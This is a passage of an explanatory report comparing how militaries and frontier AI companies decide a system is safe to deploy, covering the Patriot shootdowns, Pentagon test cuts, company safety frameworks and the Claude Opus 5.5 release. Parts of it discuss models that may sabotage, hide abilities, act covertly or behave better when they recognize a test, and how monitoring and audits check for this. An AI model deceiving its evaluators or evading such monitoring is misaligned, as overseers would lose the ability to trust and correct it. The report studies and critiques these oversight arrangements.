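The Patriot did well at the job it was designed for. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and almost certainly stopped all of them. The system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same weeks, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, this was a failure of validation, because the specification suited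 a different kind of war.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. At that rate, a test with 100 friendly flights would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a shootdown, and testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without one to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was lower. Many of the 41,000 sorties never came near a Patriot, so the risk per encounter was higher, but probably still too low for an ordinary test to measure.

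Testers had nevertheless seen warning signs. The task force found that the system for telling friend from foe had also performed poorly in training exercises. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, has written that the software sometimes misclassified objects in operational tests. The Army did not fully correct the problem or cover it in the crews' training. Tests can reveal a weakness long before they can measure how often it will kill someone, but the finding helps only if somebody has the authority and the will to act on it.

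Today, a weapon like this might not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that protect a base from missiles, because their intended targets are equipment. But the Tornado's crew died because the software misclassified their aircraft as a missile. The exemption therefore depends on software making the distinction it failed to make in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements, which makes independent oversight of those tests more important.

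### Britain puts a name to the risk

Britain's armed forces rely more on personal accountability. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had done the work badly and left more than 40 percent of the hazards open. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, much as shuttle officials had been reassured by earlier missions. Haddon-Cave also blamed the Ministry of Defence, which had spent years reorganizing and cutting costs.

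In 2010, the ministry set up a separate aviation safety regulator and a system of named "duty holders", who are personally accountable in law for the risk to life from flying an aircraft. Each military aircraft type has a chain of duty holders, typically the base commander, a more senior officer and the head of the service. They must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must stop the flying if it is not. If they lack the money or authority to reduce a risk, they must pass it up to someone who has both.

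This makes it harder to approve something without understanding it. A duty holder could say they had relied on the engineers, as Boeing's chief project engineer said about MCAS, but would still be accountable for the result. The American directive spreads the decision among three officials, each of whom may assume another has looked closely at the tests.

This arrangement has a weakness because duty holders also command the forces that need the aircraft, so they are under pressure to allow flights they may have a duty to refuse. The ministry therefore paired them with a regulator outside their chain of command. British policy on military AI, issued in November 2024, follows the same approach by requiring each defense organization to appoint a senior officer who answers for the responsible use of AI.

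### Orders to move faster

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that prioritized speed. It put the department on a "wartime footing" and set new timelines for AI development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October. The strategy also redefined responsible AI to include using models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that suppliers would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

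On June 5, Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and argues that competitors have deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. The updated directive could therefore loosen the review, tighten it, or do some of each.

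The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. A rule about fast-moving technology should be revisited regularly, and the 2023 version was already more than three years old. But ninety days is a short time to change it, especially for a department that needs to consult testers, lawyers and five armed services.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would protect troops and civilians. Gallego (2026) was concerned that a rapid update might speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgment. He also warned that if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick the weapon into killing civilians there.

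The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have missed the deadline or informed Congress without announcing the change. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. A November 30 memo calls for the command to start operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth has also moved to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons probably qualify for the directive's exemptions because they defend people against equipment, which would leave ordinary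 procurement and testing as the only checks that could be shortened.

### A smaller test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the independent test office to eliminate functions the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorized civilian posts before and after the order.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
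| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which covers the same audit, gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. Both counts show 30 posts after the cut. The office has since regained some of the lost posts, mostly in space and cyber, but the land warfare unit has regained only one.

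The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The drop of 92 therefore overstates the number of weapons that lost oversight they still needed. GAO did not publish how many programs left for each reason.

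The office's list of programs shrank, but not enough to make up for the staff cuts. The office had about three programs per civilian post before the cuts, almost six just afterward, and just under four in January 2026. This ratio is only a rough measure, because some posts are administrative and the count leaves out military staff. Employees told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

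The test office's coverage is thinnest in the "middle tier of acquisition," a fast-track route for prototypes and weapons that a service intends to complete within five years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts as of February 2026, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Low coverage may predate the cuts, since the law does not explicitly require the office to oversee these programs. Some employees worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

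On paper, Directive 3000.09 closes that loophole for autonomous weapons, because its testing rules apply whichever route a weapon takes and whether or not the independent office oversees it. But if a program isn't on the office's list, the service that wants the weapon also plans the tests, runs them and interprets the results.

The cuts may also have had less visible effects. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals and could deal with the services' program leaders as equals. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, according to the U.S. Senate letter. The signatories asked Hegseth to restore them. Congress had also asked the office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May.

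GAO found a greater risk of "undocumented shortfalls" but no confirmed case, so this evidence does not prove that soldiers have received a defective weapon. GAO also acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. Weapons take years to develop, so faults that a larger office would have caught may not appear for some time, and undocumented shortfalls are hard to count.

### Who oversees responsible AI

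A separate office, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, leads the department's work on responsible AI. It writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. As of February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, from image analysis to target recognition.

GAO's October audit found that the office had supported this work since 2022 but struggled with staffing and collaboration. The office has a forum where officials are supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI, and GAO recommended that it define the members' roles and decide how often they should meet. Without settled duties or a schedule, the forum can hardly act as a sign-off authority. GAO also recommended that the office address its workforce needs, and that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

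The office has also lost some of its standing. Until August 2025, its head reported to the deputy secretary of defense, but the head now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also promotes new technology. Within the office, one division is responsible both for testing AI rigorously and for streamlining the rules that slow its adoption. These tasks can support each other, since commanders are more likely to use a system they trust. But when a deadline is close, the division will be under pressure to neglect testing in order to speed adoption.

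### Does slow fielding cost lives?

In November 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. He said the aim was to accept more "acquisition risk" in return for less "operational risk", Military Times reported. He meant that delay endangers troops. While a new defense goes through years of development, soldiers face the enemy's drones without it, and those casualties don't appear in any test report. Kalra and Groves made a similar argument for releasing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect.

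GAO's 2025 report on testing found delays, with 79 major programs expecting to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Automation may also save lives directly. The US government argues, according to the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less harmful to civilians.

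But the argument supports less testing only if testing causes the delay. Program managers often blame delays on problems found in tests. GAO, which compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine", says programs often begin with unrealistic plans and tests reveal problems that were already there. If a service skips the test, the problem remains and its soldiers discover it later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly despite using the fast track more, and suggested that requiring mature technologies could help.

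GAO proposes involving testers earlier and testing in short, repeated cycles, as leading companies do. That could make development both faster and safer, though it would require more skilled testers. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, but according to the letter from Congress, it had carried out none by August 2026.

Speed is easiest to justify for cheap equipment that defends troops already under attack and whose failures mostly affect the enemy's drones. It is much harder to justify for weapons that choose targets near civilians or friendly forces, because the people killed by a mistake are not the ones who gain from an early release. Applying one policy of speed to both overlooks this difference. The directive's exemptions partly reflect it, but even a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people, as the Patriot has.

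### What the records show about motive

Hegseth gave his reasons openly, whereas in the Uber case investigators had to infer a motive from the timing of emails. In a May 2025 memo, he complained of redundant functions "affecting our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter" and projected savings of $300 million a year. In November, another memo ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of an effort to field urgently needed weapons faster.

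The cuts to the test office therefore meet the first two conditions for showing that competition weakened a readiness decision, because an independent check existed and Hegseth reduced the capacity to carry it out. They come close to meeting the third. The records link the cuts to speed, and military speed only matters in relation to an enemy, so connecting the cuts to competition takes only a short inference. However, the passages made public do not name a rival or a particular deadline, and saving money was a second motive. The cuts weakened the checking, but the written criteria remain as strict as they were in 2023.

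The motive for the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 is on record, because the president named competitors as a reason to move faster. But no update has been published, so nobody outside the government can say whether any of the criteria have changed.

Congress could restore some of the lost oversight. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider adding the fast-track programs to the test office's legal duties, and the defense act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's director to do the job. In summer 2026, a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which will bind the Pentagon only if they become law. The new command may not have to wait for Congress. Its planners wrote in their November memo that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

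## How do frontier AI companies decide to release a model?

In the United States and Europe, the company that builds a frontier AI model decides whether to release it. The company does not need government approval first, whereas aircraft designs need approval from the FAA and medical devices from the FDA. Each leading company follows its own safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. The framework includes capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company should strengthen its safeguards.

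METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea of a frontier AI safety policy. Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such a policy.

### What triggers stronger safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds. One concerns misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

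| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Programs that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and a constant search for ways around the screening |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
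| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Published assessments of the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

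The policy also describes what a developer should be able to show at each threshold. For known weapons, this is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument would closely resemble a safety case, but whoever approves it has to decide what counts as "strong" and "significantly". Anthropic calls these standards recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them unilaterally. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

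The research threshold gives testers a number to measure against, but Anthropic has acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the company's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the speedup, which requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. In July, the company specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors held the overall pace steady.

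OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of model capability, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

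Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". The previous version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Google merged the last two in April 2026 and raised its security standard, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

These choices affect what a company must do in response to a test result. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability but has no threshold for it, so a large improvement does not automatically require the company to act. The same improvement could move an OpenAI model to the next level.

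### From test scores to a verdict

Companies test for dangerous capabilities with question sets, simulated tasks and attempts by experts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, includes tests on laboratory protocols, failed experiments and virology. These tests measure what the model knows, while the threshold concerns what a person could do with its help in a real laboratory. Scores can't be converted directly into that kind of risk, so experts have to judge how much added danger a high score indicates.

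Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but it dropped this requirement in October 2024. Its staff must now argue that a model is far enough below a threshold, using whatever evidence they consider best. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. This reasoning is fair, since a test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous one. But staff can now choose the evidence after seeing how the model performs. The researchers who tested IDx-DR, the diabetic eye test, could not do this because they had fixed their pass marks and statistical plan in advance.

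Judgment matters most when a model gets close to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

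OpenAI reached the opposite result in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert opinions and a few days of test results. Requiring proof that a model is below the threshold is cautious, because weak evidence then leads to stronger safeguards, but the company itself decides when the evidence is sufficient.

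### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Other staff criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model.

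Neither the chief executive nor the Responsible Scaling Officer is an independent assessor. The chief executive is responsible for the company's sales as well as its safety. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the policy and may propose changes to it, which the board must approve.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint directors, normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The trust can demand an outside review and approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy gives reviewers 30 days from receiving the report to comment, so their objections may arrive after the decision.

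Anthropic gives dissenting employees more protection than Uber or Boeing seems to have given. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must be able to reach a board member. These measures make a warning more likely to reach someone senior, but they do not give anyone below the chief executive and the officer the power to stop a release.

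OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Senior leadership decides and can reject the recommendation. Since September 2024, a safety committee of the board has had the authority to delay a release until OpenAI addresses the committee's concerns. The committee's members do not run the product schedule, but they depend on the company's staff for information.

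Google has disclosed less. Its February 2025 framework named internal councils that would approve the response when a model neared a critical level. The 2026 version added a section on governance, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it "thin" and finds that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

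None of the three frameworks gives an outside body a veto, but a company can choose to hold back a release. Anthropic did so on November 30, when it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Where other developers differ

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical pass marks in its framework of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Outsiders can check criteria like these, but a model that lies 40 percent of the time would pass. A criterion can be precise and still be lax.

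Meta's February 2025 framework began by identifying specific catastrophes. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of them, so a model that increased a danger that already existed without it might be rated lower.

METR's list of twelve included none of the leading Chinese developers. In China, an outside body can refuse a launch. Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments required acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of test questions. The questions mostly concerned forbidden content, such as political subversion or discrimination. The standard included little testing of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

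Several Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model the way Waymo recalled its software, so the release decision has to be right the first time.

### One release: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, three weeks after Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that keep it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

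When an AI company releases a model, it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. The table shows the main conclusions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and how the company reached them.

| Question | Evidence | Conclusion | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it help make known weapons? | Biology and chemistry tests | Treated as able to | Caution |
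| Can it help make novel weapons? | Results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1 | No | Expert judgment, by comparison |
| Can it automate AI research? | No sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI | No | Measurement, then judgment |
| Is it dangerously misaligned? | Simulated scenarios, and an argument published in August | Risk is "low" | Judgment |
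| Can it carry out new kinds of cyberattack? | Scores equal to or above those of Mythos 5.1 on every reported test | No sign of it | Judgment, with no threshold |

The decision on novel weapons closely resembles the FDA's 510(k) route, with Mythos 5.1 as the older device. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it thought would keep the model from replacing scarce experts, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. The comparison was reasonable and saved work, since the company had just studied a similar model. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had reached its conclusion with some uncertainty, which also applies to the conclusion about Opus 5.5. If each new model is cleared because it is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of small steps could cross the threshold without any one of them looking decisive.

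An error in judging whether a model crosses the threshold might matter less than it seems, because Anthropic plans to respond to a crossing by extending its existing protections to more uses. It released Opus 5.5 with the "expanded" biological safeguards it already used on Fable.

The number in the research threshold limited Anthropic's discretion somewhat, because a clear doubling of its pace would have been hard to explain away. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling. The other half of the finding, that Opus 5.5 remained "far from substituting" for the company's researchers, was a judgment about what researchers do. A finding that a model is below a threshold can go out of date quickly. Two months later, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary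 of a *Financial Times* report.

#### The alignment assessment

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit that puts the model into simulated situations and scores its behavior. Across the audit's roughly 2,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Opus 5.5 was much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits users had set.

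The audit is useful for comparing models, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if a model behaved perfectly in 2,000 independent scenarios, we could conclude from the 3/*p* formula only that it fails in fewer than about one in 670 scenarios. The scenarios are also not a random sample of real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore makes a broader argument, in the form of a safety case built on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of its behavior. Others concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Setting out the claims separately lets critics attack the weakest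 one. Some of Anthropic's conclusions are fairly modest. For example, it finds it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training methods had produced such hidden misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

The August report focused on Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", and Anthropic applied the report's conclusion to Opus 5.5. The better audit scores support doing so, but they don't show what probability "low" means, and the summary of the system card doesn't give one.

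#### Results that did not stop the release

When testers ran the models as agents without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model they evaluated. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, although it improved on biological weapons.

Anthropic relied on separate screening programs to cover the first problem, although these, like any guard around a learned component, catch only what their designers anticipated. Because Opus 5.5 was better at hacking, the company temporarily set the screening to block more requests, including some harmless ones. It found no evidence of a critical way around the screening.

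The summary does not mention a pass mark that any of the weaker results would have missed. As at Waymo, reviewers weighed good and bad results together, so outsiders can't easily tell what result would have stopped the release.

Anthropic gave its reasons for releasing Claude Opus 5.5 mainly in a product announcement. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, and had the best audit scores to date. Anthropic's policy requires its periodic Risk Reports to explain why benefits justify risks, but it does not require this explanation for each release. No one had to publish a comparison of the benefits and risks that Opus 5.5 would add.

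#### What the outside testers could do

Frontier Design and METR both tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to check whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

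When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its findings (METR, 2026). But OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual restrictions and access to its raw reasoning, which makes it harder for a model to hide what it can do.

METR comes close to being an independent assessor, but it depends on AI companies for access, and they can release a model despite its objections. Its access is improving. METR (2026) published early observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and pointed readers to a separate assessment that drew on far more internal information. By then, Anthropic had also begun working with evaluators embedded in the company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

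### What happens after an update

Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when new features or a new form of access make the old assessment inapplicable. Google's framework calls for another assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities. Each company decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment, just as a drone's developers must decide whether it "substantially" differs from the version that senior officials approved.

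These rules mainly concern more capable models, but a company can also change the safeguards around an existing one. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests. The company wanted to stop turning away legitimate users, and it continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but a medical device manufacturer that loosened an alarm this much would probably need either a new submission to the FDA or a plan that the agency had already approved.

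System cards describe a model's safeguards on the day of release. To track later changes, the nonprofit SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that most scores stayed flat from early October to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to 57 percent. That change is good for users and does not mean the model also answered more of the dangerous prompts, but it shows that a model can behave quite differently a few weeks after an outsider has tested it.

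### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, define in advance which risks they will accept, and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They must also have outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

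The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission cannot block a first release by withholding approval, but it can act once the model is on the market, much as NHTSA can with cars.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

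SB 53 lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but companies still write them. A developer that lowers its standard must publish the change and its reasons, and then only has to meet the lower standard. The fines are also small for companies of this size, so the law's main effect is probably to make it riskier for a company to depart from its framework without saying so.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original text would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the same kind of criterion California's DMV applies to driverless cars. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

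Companies have responded with a second set of documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the European code, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework.

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Breaking it would embarrass a company, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

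### Five fields compared

Frontier AI is the only one of the five fields in which no US federal or state official has to approve any deployment in advance. Self-driving cars come closest, since their rules vary by state.

| Field | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Who signs and who can refuse | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Limits on failure rates by severity, and no single failure that causes a catastrophe | Hazard analysis, calculated failure rates, disciplined software work | The FAA, which delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees | Amended certificate and new analysis |
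| Medicine | Similarity to an older device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Performance tests, sometimes a clinical trial | The FDA, or a notified body in the EU | New submission, or a change control plan approved in advance |
| Self-driving cars | No "unreasonable risk", plus targets the company keeps private | Test miles, simulation and a safety case, mostly from the company | The company, and in California the DMV | Internal review of each release, and state approval for new territory |
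| Military | Failures reduced to "acceptable levels", with appropriate human judgment | Realistic tests and a legal review | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | New tests, and a new senior review if the weapon differs substantially |
| Frontier AI | The company's own thresholds, and its judgment that the safeguards are adequate | Capability tests, alignment audits, some outside testing | Company executives, though the EU can restrict a model after release | New analysis if the company finds the change significant |

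## Has competition weakened frontier AI release decisions?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready, citing competition as a reason. This is the clearest case so far of competition, rather than a deadline, weakening a readiness criterion. The evidence about individual releases is weaker. Much of it comes from unnamed employees, who mostly describe rushed tests rather than skipped ones. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models or delayed training them while competing with each other.

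The table applies the three conditions used for Boeing and Uber.

| Case | Existing criterion or step | What the company did | Link to a rival or deadline | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Microsoft tested without it | None on record | A former OpenAI employee, then Microsoft |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests under a new safety framework | OpenAI fitted them into about a week | A launch date just ahead of a Google event | Unnamed staff; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
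| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A public pledge to report on tests | Google published the report weeks after release | Timing only | Public record |
| OpenAI models, spring 2025 | Months of testing by custom, with no written minimum | OpenAI gave some testers days | Pressure to keep its lead | Unnamed staff and testers |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Review by expert testers, who had no veto | OpenAI launched despite their doubts | None on record | OpenAI |
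| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Safeguards set by a model's capability | OpenAI allowed itself to relax them | A rival's release would be the trigger | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | A promise to pause | Anthropic dropped it | Rivals' progress | Anthropic |

### Five releases

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before the public used them. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that small tests of its Bing search engine had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft's motive is much less clear, because although it wanted to win search users from Google, no public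 record connects that aim to the test in India.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that safety staff had squeezed their tests into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

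If the unnamed employees are right, this case has both a fixed date and a named rival, which the records on Uber's test cars did not show. It is less certain that OpenAI weakened a requirement, because its five-month-old framework set no minimum time for testing and the company did run the tests. The finding about persuasion suggests that the hurry mattered anyway, because OpenAI might have caught the problem before launch with more time to check the results.

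The *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Days later, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company's revised framework relied more on automated tests to keep up with faster product development, though OpenAI kept human-led tests.

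Both sides could be right. A computer can ask a model thousands of prewritten questions overnight, so testing for a known danger need not take months, but finding a danger that nobody has written a test for requires people with time to explore.

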